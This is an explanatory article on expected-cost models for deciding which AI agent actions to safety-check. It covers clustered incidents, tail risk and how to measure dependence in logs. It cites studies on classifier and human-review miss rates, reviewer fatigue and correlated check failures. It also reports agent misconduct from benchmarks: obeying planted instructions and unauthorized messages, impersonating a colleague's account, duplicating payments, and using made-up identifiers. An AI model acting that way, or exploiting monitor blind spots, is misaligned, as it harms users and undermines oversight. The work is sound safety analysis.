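# Expected-cost models of safety checks when incidents are linked or unfold over several steps

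## What an expected-cost model of a safety check assumes

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and moving money. Some of these actions do damage, so operators put safety checks in front of them. A check can be anything from a fixed rule that runs in milliseconds to a person who reads each request before approving it. Checks take time and money, so someone has to decide which actions to check.

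An expected-cost model decides whether to run a check by comparing its cost with the loss it should prevent, averaged over all occasions, including the many on which nothing would have gone wrong. Meteorologists worked out the same comparison for weather warnings decades ago. A grower covers the crop when the chance of frost exceeds the cost of covering it divided by the loss if frost hits it uncovered.

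The simplest expected-cost model, called the independent-action model, assumes that each action has a fixed chance of going wrong that no other action affects. Real incidents often don't fit this assumption, because one incident can set off another, several can share a cause, and some harm takes several steps.

### Terms

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent mistakes. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, used a pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

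The delete command is an action, meaning one thing an agent does that can affect the world, such as a tool call, a file change or a payment. A cycle is one pass of the agent's loop, in which it observes (here, the list of branches), decides, and takes one action. A run is all the cycles the agent spends on one task. If the deletion wipes out a colleague's unfinished work, that is an incident, an event that causes a loss the operator did not accept. Just before the deletion, with the over-broad pattern ready, there is only a hazard, a state in which no loss has occurred but from which an incident can follow. The line between the two is harder to draw than it looks. Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on the proposed definitions of AI incidents and hazards in OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

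A safety check is a test by a rule, a model or a person that can stop an action or a run. Its detection rate, d, is the share of incidents or hazards it catches when the operator applies it. The check raises a false alarm when it stops a harmless action, such as deleting a branch that the user wanted deleted.

### The baseline rule

Take a single action with incident probability p and loss L. If the operator lets it through unchecked, the expected loss is p·L. If the operator checks it, three costs replace that one. The check has a price, c, which the operator pays whether or not anything is wrong. Some incidents slip past, at an expected cost of (1 − d)·p·L. And the check stops a share f of harmless actions, each of which costs an amount a in delay or rework, which adds (1 − p)·f·a. Checking is the cheaper course when

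c + (1 − d)·p·L + (1 − p)·f·a < p·L

and, after subtracting (1 − d)·p·L from both sides, when

d·p·L > c + (1 − p)·f·a.

On the left is the loss the check should prevent. On the right are its price and the expected cost of its false alarms.

Most published rules are special cases of the baseline rule. With a perfect check and no false alarms, the condition simplifies to p > c/L, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to AI answers that a person might review. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should be reviewed if review costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of the agent's chance of being right. If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, the agent should ask whenever that chance is below 75%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of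 Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer and subtracts the errors that remain after review, which gives the baseline rule without its false-alarm term.

The model's terms are easier to define than to estimate. The term d, for example, counts only incidents stopped, so a check that notices a problem without altering what happens next has a d of zero. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that information about an action that will go ahead regardless never lowers its expected loss. The paper's example is an agent with a customer's address stored sixty days ago. The agent can ship routine printed matter there unchecked, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and should decline to ship if it cannot confirm. Only L differs between the two parcels. The baseline rule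 covers shipping unchecked and checking first, but not declining outright, which can have the lowest expected cost when the stakes are high and the check is unreliable.

The value of p has to be estimated from ordinary traffic. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which defines detection and false-alarm rates much as above, warns against taking the frequency of errors from a test set with planted errors. The agent's own estimate is no better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight language models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also prove that a systematic bias in either direction raises expected cost.

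False alarms can account for almost none of the expected cost or most of it. In Anthropic's test of its classifier, a model that screens agent actions, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents, and a wrongly blocked action usually required one retry. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, so d was about 0.83, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

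### A running example

An agent takes 200 actions per run. Each action has a probability p = 0.0005 of causing an incident, and an incident costs L = $5,000. A check catches a fraction d = 0.8 of incidents and costs c = $3, the price of roughly three minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. False alarms cost nothing.

The check costs $3 per action and prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.0005 × $5,000 = $2.00, so the operator should skip it. Over a whole run, skipping every check leaves an expected loss of $500. Checking every action costs $600 and leaves $100 of expected loss, for a total of $700. Even a perfect check would prevent only $2.50 of expected loss per action, which is less than the $3 it costs.

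Skipping the check has the lower expected cost, but the chance of at least one incident in a run is still 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%. Under the model, fewer than one run in 200 should contain two or more incidents.

The conclusion would reverse if p were 0.00075 instead of 0.0005. An operator who had seen five incidents in 10,000 actions would estimate p at 0.0005, but the usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 0.00016 to 0.0012, and the break-even point is well inside that range.

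### The five assumptions

The arithmetic for a single action is sound. Extending it by multiplication to a run of actions, or to several checks, requires five further assumptions.

1. Incidents do not affect one another: a bad deletion at action 40 leaves the chance of an incident at action 41 where it was.
2. Each incident begins and ends within one cycle, so the action that a check could stop is also the action that does all the harm.
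3. Losses add up, so two incidents in a run cost $10,000, neither more because the second strikes a weakened system nor less because both ruin the same file.
4. Checks miss independently: an incident that got past one check is no harder than average for the next check to catch, and no check grows worse with use.
5. The probability p is constant, the same for the first action as for the two-hundredth and for a file search as for a payment.

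Some of these assumptions can fail without changing the expected cost, because many forms of dependence leave an average unchanged. Still, none is safe to accept without evidence, and existing evidence suggests that at least three are false.

Operators plainly do not believe the fifth assumption. Anthropic's system allows file searches and edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, which it reserves for shell commands, web requests and other actions that can do real damage.

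The second assumption fails whenever an action goes wrong without an error message. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested edits that replace lines in a file by line number. After the file shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits overwrote the wrong text and reported success. The corruption then stays in the file until a later step encounters it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports unusually direct data on the fourth assumption. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, against about 15% of those it blocked. A model that assumed independent misses would predict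 13.6% in both groups, and so would overestimate how often people catch what the classifier misses by a factor of more than two. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and testers with no stake in the code may pay less attention than its owners would, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use, though the direction of the results probably does.

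When a reviewer's detection rate falls with workload, each false alarm makes later misses more likely because it uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. Sending every action to that reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. This result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it, because its shape follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed and one person labeled the 125 test actions.

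### Why people use it anyway

The independent-action model needs four or five numbers. An auditor can question each one separately, recompute the verdict on paper, and see which estimate the verdict depends on. More elaborate models, such as the one in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which schedules checks across a run, also need quantities that few operators have measured.

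Sometimes the model is also a fair description. An agent that approves loan applications from unrelated people, one at a time, comes close to making separate gambles, as long as one faulty rule does not sway them all. And many decisions are nowhere near the break-even point. Althoubi's checker for shell commands takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so its price hardly matters. It catches 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones, or 7% if it holds back on ambiguous cases. Put a free check with a 10% false-alarm rate into the running example, keep d at 0.8, and it pays for itself so long as a false alarm costs less than about $20. No refinement of the model is likely to overturn that. (Whether a checker for invalid commands would catch the $5,000 incidents is another matter, since a perfectly valid command can delete the wrong thing.)

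### What checks cost in practice

The cost c seems the easiest number to find. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured it for agents that work over many cycles. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent acts as a customer-service clerk, talks to a simulated customer and changes records under written company rules. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times.

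Each model worked in three arrangements, for 2,970 runs in all. In the first, it acted directly. In the second, it served in turn as planner, actor, and verifier, and the verifier could reject the actor's proposal. The third added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions. The actor had up to three attempts per cycle, and its last proposal went through even if the verifier rejected it.

The two arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Tokens rose faster than calls because planning and verification messages lengthen the transcript that later calls take as input. These figures overstate how much the verifier alone adds, because both arrangements also added a planner and no arrangement had a planner without a verifier. The added cost is small. GPT-OSS-20B went from 32,500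 tokens per airline run to 90,100, which adds about six cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, so a price of $3 per action fits human review rather than a model verifier.

The benefit of the spending is less clear. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet with the rules in the verifier's instructions, only 0.6% of those runs finished the task without a violation, compared with none in the plain arrangement. The highest rate of safe completion in any setting was 5.3%. Sah and colleagues attribute the gap to poor recovery, since an agent told that its proposal is unacceptable seldom finds an acceptable one.

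That is probably only part of it. Their audit found made-up or ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, when a customer would not give his details, the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" instead. The verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Such a check can stop nearly everything it counts as a violation and still approve the most common kind. In the baseline rule, d and L must therefore refer to the same events, and a 94% interception rate does not estimate d if it does not cover the costly incidents.

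The formula also needs to change when an agent recovers poorly from being stopped. Under the baseline rule, a stopped incident costs nothing further. If stopping it leaves the task unfinished, at a cost of s, the check saves only d·p·(L − s). With s = $500, the saving in the running example drops from $2.00 to $1.80. If the mistake would have cost only $600, stopping it would save just $100, and the check would hardly be worth having. The size of s depends heavily on the agent. The small models discussed above completed fewer than three in ten tasks even without a verifier, whereas Anthropic says its own agent usually finds a safer route after a block.

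The same logs can be used to check whether damage adds up. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when nothing went wrong. The success rate was 2.6 points lower in runs with a rejection by the verifier, and 8.2 points lower in runs with an error from the environment, such as a malformed tool call. If these losses added up, the success rate would have been 10.8 points lower in runs that had both, but it was 13.6 points lower. The extra loss does not necessarily mean that one problem made the other worse, because hard tasks may produce more of both. Either way, a model that adds up separate losses would have underestimated the combined loss.

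## When dependence between incidents changes the expected cost

Links between incidents do not, on their own, make the independent-action model's expected loss wrong. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the things being summed affect one another. Mathematicians call this rule linearity of expectation. If action i causes an incident with probability pᵢ, and every incident costs L, the expected loss over a run of n actions is

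L·(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

however the incidents bunch together. The formula has two conditions. Losses must add up, and each pᵢ must be a marginal probability, meaning the overall chance of an incident at that action, averaged over everything that may have happened before it.

### The same average from different patterns

The running example averages 0.1 incidents per run. If the incidents are independent, 9.5% of runs have at least one.

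Now suppose incidents always come in groups of ten. In 99% of runs nothing goes wrong, and in the other 1%, ten of the 200 actions, chosen at random, cause incidents. The marginal probability of an incident at any action is 0.01 × 10/200 = 0.0005, the same as before, so the expected loss is still $500 per run. The $3 check still saves only $2.00 per action, so the operator should skip it in both cases.

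An operator who tracked only the share of runs with an incident would think the grouped pattern much safer, since it affects 1% of runs instead of 9.5%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a measured average correlation of about 0.3 between the errors of the two stages in a pipeline that classifies network attacks. If each stage fails 5% of the time, that correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure from 9.75% to 8.33% and raises the chance that both stages fail from 0.25% to 1.67%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 either way.

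Positive correlation between every pair of failures does not guarantee this effect. Li constructs two cases with three possible failures, each with probability 0.5. In both cases, every pair of failures occurs together with probability 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 expected under independence. Yet the chance of at least one failure is 0.73 in one case and 0.96 in the other, compared with 0.875 under independence. The expected number of failures is 1.5 in all three situations. Knowing every pairwise correlation may therefore not be enough to predict how many runs will be affected.

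### Probabilities that leave out repeat incidents

Linearity helps only if the operator has the right p, and common ways of collecting data produce a different number. If a test program halts each run at its first incident, or staff file one report per run however many incidents occurred, the records contain only first incidents. When incidents are independent, the records miss few of them, because there are 0.095 first incidents per run out of 0.1 incidents in total. In the grouped pattern there are only 0.01 first incidents per run, so the estimate of p falls to a tenth of its true value and the estimated loss falls from $500 to $50.

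Testing each action from a clean starting state causes a similar error. An action's conditional hazard is the chance of an incident at that action given what has already happened in the run. These tests measure it only when nothing has gone wrong yet. In the grouped pattern, an incident at the first action raises the chance of one at the second from 0.0005 to about 0.045, and tests that always start clean do not measure the higher figure.

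### Losses that do not add up

Dependence also matters when ten incidents in one run cause a greater total loss than ten incidents spread over ten runs. For example, if the loss is proportional to the square of the number of incidents in a run, N, then two incidents in a run cause four times the loss of one. If a single incident causes a loss of 1, the expected loss per run is the average of N², which equals the variance of N plus the square of its mean.

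- With independent incidents, the variance is 0.10 and the squared mean is 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.11 units.
- With groups of ten, 1% of runs lose 100 units each, so the expected loss is 1.0 unit.

Grouping makes the same number of incidents about nine times as expensive and reverses the decision about the check, even though p is 0.0005 in both cases. At $5,000 per unit, independent incidents cost $550 per run unchecked. Checking every action costs $600 and leaves $102 of expected loss, so the operator should still skip it. Grouped incidents cost $5,000 per run unchecked. If the check catches each of the ten independently with probability 0.8, checking leaves $280 of expected loss and brings the total to $880, so the operator should check every action.

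The square is only an illustration, but losses could plausibly grow faster than the number of incidents. One reason is that reviewers miss more when many actions need attention at once, which Nagaraj and Lee (2026) also include in their model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Another comes from a theoretical analysis of markets in *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026), which finds that trading agents that respond to the same cost factors can each pass an individual audit while their combined excess cost grows quadratically.

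Total loss can also grow more slowly than the number of incidents. If ten bad edits all ruin the same file, and restoring it costs $5,000 no matter how many edits there were, the expected cost of the grouped pattern is $50 per run. The independent-action model's estimate of $500 is therefore ten times too high.

A related error is to multiply the averages of quantities that rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated half a million sessions of a customer-service agent, 3% of which came under attack. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and each harmful action reached 2.5 times as far. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration, so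 the factor of two is not an estimate for any real agent. An operator can avoid the error by setting L to the average loss over actual incidents, which gives attacks their proper weight, rather than estimating L from ordinary traffic.

### What the check really prevents

Under the baseline rule, a check gets credit only for preventing the incident it catches. If a run has ten incidents costing $5,000 each and the first triggered the other nine, stopping the first saves $50,000. If one bad instruction caused all ten separately, stopping the first saves only $5,000 unless the operator also ends the run. The logs may look similar in both cases.

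Some harm arises only from a combination of actions, as when an agent reads a confidential file and later posts a summary of it on a public page. If the agent has permission for both actions, separate tests will assign each a zero probability of harm, and the model will add these to get an expected cost of zero.

The model can also overestimate the benefit of a second check. Two checks that each catch 80% of incidents let 4% through if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Systems built on one language model may be closer to the second case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Those agents were doing the work rather than checking it, so the result only suggests that checks might also fail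 together.

### When the worst runs matter more than the average

A company that runs thousands of unrelated tasks a day can reasonably aim for the lowest average cost, but a small firm that one $50,000 loss would bankrupt cannot. For that firm, dependence between incidents matters even when losses are additive and every p is correct. Three measures describe how large the losses are in bad runs.

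Variance is the average squared distance of the loss from its mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars. It counts unusually good and unusually bad runs alike, while the other two measures depend only on the worst cases, say the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain the difference between these two in *Expected Shortfall*. Value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst cases, and conditional value at risk, which they call expected shortfall, is the average loss among them.

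For the running example, with every incident costing $5,000, the two patterns compare as follows.

| Measure, per run | Independent incidents | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with an incident | 9.5% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $500 | $500 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | $1,580 | $4,970 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% of runs | $5,000 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of runs | $5,480 | $10,000 |
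| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% of runs | $7,410 | $50,000 |

The grouped pattern is safer by value at risk, which is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of runs. One in five of the pattern's worst runs loses $50,000 and the rest lose nothing, so its value at risk is zero. Its conditional value at risk, the average loss over those same runs, is $10,000.

A common software shortcut can get this calculation wrong because it averages every run whose loss is at least the value at risk. In the grouped pattern the value at risk is zero, so the shortcut averages all runs and returns $500 instead of $10,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that definitions that agree for smoothly varying losses can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it always does when losses come from counting incidents. The safe method is to sort the runs by loss and average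 exactly the worst 5%, splitting ties where necessary.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the worst 1% of sessions had a value at risk of about $17,000 and a conditional value at risk of about $166,000. As the simulated operator added review and rollback, value at risk fell below the chosen limit of $2,500, but conditional value at risk stayed above it because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 still got through. An operator watching only value at risk would have missed these transfers.

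These measures can justify a check that the baseline rule rejects. Checking every action in the running example has a net cost of $200 per run. If incidents are independent, checking lowers the average loss in the worst 1% of runs from $7,410 to about $5,100. If they come in groups of ten, it lowers that average from $50,000 to $10,000. A cautious operator might well pay the $200 when incidents are grouped but not when they are independent.

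Dependence also affects how much running more agents reduces the reserve needed per agent. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against recoverable losses at the 99% level. The reserve per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when the 256 agents shared one underlying model.

Tail measures need far more data than averages do. An operator who watches 300 runs of the grouped pattern has about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents, whereas 300 runs with independent incidents would show about thirty. Insurers have methods for losses that hit many customers at once, but according to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), there are too few records of AI catastrophes to fit those methods directly. Methods designed for agents may also reintroduce the assumption of independence. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025)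 estimates value at risk for workflows of several agents. Its accuracy guarantee requires the agents' losses to be independent, although its estimates also held up in tests where the guarantee did not apply.

### An experiment with four hazards at once

Combining hazards does not always make the measured damage worse than the sum of its parts. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps for things like email, payments and shopping. They ran each task in a clean version, in versions with one planted hazard, and in a version with all the hazards that fitted the task, which was usually four:

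- a message from someone the user knows, asking for a change to the task that only the user could authorize;
- text in a record asking whoever reads it to do something unrelated;
- a request that requires changing something in an app the task does not need;
- an error on one of the agent's own changes, such as a payment, that does not reveal whether the change took effect.

The models passed 69.5% of the clean tasks on average. The hazards lowered the pass rate by 31.8, 6.7, 15.9 and 12.9 points respectively when planted one at a time, a total of 67.3 points. Planting them together lowered it by only 38.2 points, to 31.3%.

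Much of the gap arises because a run can fail only once. GPT-5.6 Sol's four separate drops, for example, add up to 125.5 points, although it passed only 92.5% of the clean tasks. Lia and Dipta calculate that independent hazards, which would sometimes overlap by chance, would have left an overall pass rate of 21.4%, a drop of about 48 points. Chance overlap therefore accounts for about 19 of the 29 points between the sum of the separate drops and the observed drop. The other ten reflect dependence, and all 16 models did better with the combined hazards than expected under independence.

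Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often break the same tasks. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because overlap alone could never make the pass rate rise as hazards are added. Claude Opus 5 passed 35.4% of tasks when the unauthorized message was the only hazard and 45.8% when all four were present, and three other models showed the same pattern. Across all the models, agents obeyed the message in 43.1% of runs when it appeared alone and in 36.5% when it appeared with the other hazards. Several odd requests together may make an agent more suspicious of each, although the experiment did not test this.

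Of the failures that Lia and Dipta's grading program flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% were of a type that occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs. This figure is an upper limit on the share caused by real interactions between hazards, because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, and a failure that happens half the time will often be missing from the matching run by chance.

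These results don't show that combined hazards cost less. A pass rate indicates roughly what share of runs had an incident, and that share falls when several failures occur in the same run. Each hazard had its own type of failure, such as obeying the unauthorized message. Counting each type at most once per run, the failure rates add up to 128 per 100 runs across the four single-hazard versions and 113 in the combined version. By that count, the combined hazards produced 88% as many failures as the separate ones, whereas the pass rate suggests 57%.

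A run can also pass even though it caused a loss. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error, and in one attempt the agent paid that person again without checking. The run passed every requirement because the test checked who had received money and whether each payment was $200, not how many payments each person got. Across the experiment, about a fifth of the runs in which a repeated action took effect twice still passed. Conversely, an agent that notices a problem and stops has failed the task, though the user may have lost only time.

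A pass rate also does not distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Agents followed the unauthorized message in 44.8% of runs when it involved money or credentials and in 45.9% when it asked for a change that was easy to reverse. To turn such results into an expected loss, an operator would have to estimate the loss from each type of failure and then examine how the total grows when several occur in one run.

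### Matching the symptom to a model

Different mechanisms can produce clusters of incidents, so clustering alone doesn't show which model is right. Nagaraj and Lee use two mechanisms, a common factor that shifts the risk of many agents at once and a self-exciting process in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyze a third, in which an agent commits to a wrong intermediate result and nothing later reveals the mistake. The table lists what an operator might observe and the kind of model that fits it.

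| Symptom | Kind of model |
|---|---|
| Incidents cluster, but losses add up, stopping one incident leaves the others unchanged, and only the average matters | The independent-action model, with marginal probabilities that count every incident |
| A run with several incidents costs much more, or much less, than the same incidents spread over separate runs | A model of the number of incidents per run, with a loss attached to each number |
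| Incidents are both likelier and costlier under certain conditions, such as an attack | Separate estimates of p and L for each condition, weighted by how often it occurs |
| The chance of an incident jumps after an earlier one and then fades | A trigger model, such as a self-exciting process |
| Something goes wrong early, and the loss appears several cycles later | A model with states, in which a hazard persists until a check finds it or it causes a loss |
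| Every action looks harmless alone, but certain combinations or sequences do damage | A model that scores combinations of actions or the run's history |
| Several actions or checks fail in the same runs, in no particular order, often after a change to something they share | A common-cause model |
| The average loss is acceptable, but one bad run could be ruinous | Whichever model above fits the mechanism, judged by conditional value at risk as well as expected loss |

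## How to measure dependence in agent logs

To choose among these models, an operator needs measurements from the agent's logs. The operator first decides what counts as one incident, then links the incidents in each run to their origins. The next two steps are to compare the chance of an incident before and after an earlier one has occurred, and to compare the spread of incidents across runs with the spread expected if incidents were independent. The fifth step is to work out how many independent observations the log is worth. The calculations are short, but interpreting them is harder because tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same clusters as incidents that trigger one another.

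Most published data concern task errors, meaning mistakes that spoil a result or waste effort, rather than incidents.

### What to count

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A program that flagged every faulty turn would record more than 80 events, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. An operator worried about unauthorized account changes should count one incident and treat the waiting as a task error.

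Operators also need a rule for counting retries. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026), which labels 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, counts repeated failed attempts as one error until the agent recovers, and any recurrence after that as a new error. An operator who counts every retry as a separate error will find strong dependence that comes from the counting rule alone.

As in the AppWorld experiment, counting failed tasks is a poor substitute for counting incidents. AgentS4D, a benchmark by Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), plants attacks in the messages, files, web pages and tools that an agent uses for office work. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, meaning the agent attempted or carried out something prohibited. The agent still completed its assigned task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a log of failed tasks would have missed nearly all of them. It completed its task in about 86% of the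 other runs, some of which had crashed or left incomplete records.

### Linking incidents to an origin

Someone has to trace each incident back through the log to the earliest fault that led to it. Incidents with the same origin belong to one group. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, recording where the fault entered, how it spread, and where the failure became visible. Their scheme also labels each causal link as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized. Operators should use these labels too, because most links inferred from an ordinary log are hypotheses.

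In the 88 runs from one collection, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Looking back only a few actions from an incident will therefore often miss its origin. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second fault with a separate cause also contributed to the failure, so tracing everything in a run to one origin would overstate the dependence.

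These labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between human labelers. In 52 of the 88 runs, the origin was within one step of the mistake that human labelers had called decisive. Across all 88, it came earlier than that mistake in 37 runs and later in 11. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the decisive mistake is the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, and the trouble may have begun at a different step. An operator could have two people label a sample of runs separately and see how often they agree.

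The links also give a first estimate of the trigger ratio λ, the average number of further incidents that one incident directly causes. This requires labels that distinguish cases where one incident caused another from cases where two incidents share a cause.

### A worked log

The invented log below covers ten runs of ten actions each. Incidents are far more common in it than in the running example, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

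| Run | Task | Actions that caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Easy | none | 0 in each run |
| 6 | Hard | 2, 3, 7, 9 | 4 |
| 7 | Hard | 4, 8 | 2 |
| 8 | Hard | 5, 9 | 2 |
| 9 | Hard | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | Hard | 8 | 1 |

Suppose the operator ignores the task column at first. The hazard ratio compares the incident rate after a run's first incident with the rate until then:

hazard ratio = (later incidents ÷ actions after the first incident) ÷ (first incidents ÷ actions up to and including the first incident).

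Runs without incidents contribute all their actions to the last term. Here runs 1 to 5 contribute 50 actions, and runs 6 to 10 contribute 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 8 = 25. These 75 actions include five first incidents, a rate of 6.7%. The other 25 actions include five later incidents, a rate of 20%, so the hazard ratio is 3.

Five incidents in each group are too few to be confident in the ratio. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96·√(1/5 + 1/5)), or about 3.5, gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.9 to 10. The problem is much worse when incidents are rare. In the running example, if incidents were independent, there would be only about 0.005 later incidents per run, so an operator would need about 4,000 runs to see twenty.

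The variance-to-mean ratio needs only the number of incidents in each run:

variance-to-mean ratio = variance of incidents per run ÷ mean incidents per run.

If incidents are independent and every action has the same probability p of causing one, the ratio of the variance to the mean of incidents per run is 1 − p, which is just under 1 when incidents are rare. In the log, the mean is 1 incident per run. The squared distances from the mean add up to 16, and dividing by nine (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 1.78. The ratio is therefore also 1.78, about twice the 0.9 expected under independence. When runs differ in length, longer ones tend to have more incidents simply because they contain more actions, so each run's count should be compared with the number expected for its length.

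Dependence also makes a log less informative than its size suggests. If observations come in clusters of size m, and two observations from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ design effect.

With each run as a cluster, m is 10. The design effect is the observed variance divided by the variance under independence, 1.78 ÷ 0.9, or about 2. ρ is therefore about 0.11, and the 100 actions give about as much information as 51 independent ones.

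Runs of the same task may also resemble one another. With each task as a cluster, m is 50 and the incident counts are 0 and 10. Their variance is 50, compared with 4.5 under independence. The design effect is therefore about 11, and the 100 actions give only as much information as about nine independent ones. The estimated incident probability of 10% then has a standard error of 10 percentage points, instead of 3 under independence. Two tasks are far too few to estimate ρ well, but because runs of the same task can be related, the cluster should be the largest unit within which outcomes may be related, usually the task.

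Resampling whole clusters gives intervals without estimating ρ. AgentS4D's 6,560 runs come from only 76 tasks, so Zhou and colleagues drew 76 tasks at random with replacement, recalculated the results from all the runs of those tasks, and repeated this 5,000 times. If two runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the 6,560 runs would provide about as much information as 690 independent ones.

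### Why hard tasks look like contagion

The hazard ratio for the whole log is 3 only because every action after an incident belongs to the hard task, while two-thirds of the other actions belong to the easy one. Within the hard task, the incident rate is 5 in 25 both up to the first incident and afterward, so the hazard ratio is 1. The variance-to-mean ratio for that task's five runs is 0.75, close to the 0.8 expected under independence. The whole log's hazard ratio and doubled variance are therefore not evidence that incidents trigger further incidents.

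Incidents may tend to occur together in the same run for two reasons. One is that an incident raises the chance of later ones, which statisticians call contagion. The other is heterogeneity, meaning that some runs are riskier from the start and an incident is only a sign of that higher risk.

A check deserves credit for preventing later incidents only under contagion, when one incident makes others more likely. An operator who mistakenly inferred contagion from this log would expect stopping the five first incidents to prevent 3.3 later ones, because the incident rate over 25 actions would fall from 20% to 6.7%. Stopping those five would actually prevent no later incidents. Checking every action in the hard task would be a better response.

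Risk can also vary within a run. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) models the dependence between successive results using unobserved factors that persist and change over time, rather than past results alone. For instance, a slow server might cause three failed calls in a row even though none of the failures affected the next.

### Comparing repeated runs of one task

Running each task several times lets an operator compare runs that share a task and an agent, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Repeated runs also show how large those differences are. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. Of 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, 65% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 22.5% had mixed results. If every run had had the same chance of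 success, about 54% would have been mixed. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.58 between two runs of the same pair.

Heterogeneity can make results look more or less stable than the independent formula suggests. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. For a session's success rate of about 19.5%, the independent formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. Counting only the variation within tasks gives 1.01 points, which corresponds to about a third of the variance, because the agent gets the same result every time on most tasks. The 1.01-point figure applies to rerunning the same tasks. For a new sample of 128 tasks, the data imply a standard error of about 3 points, because the share of easy tasks could differ.

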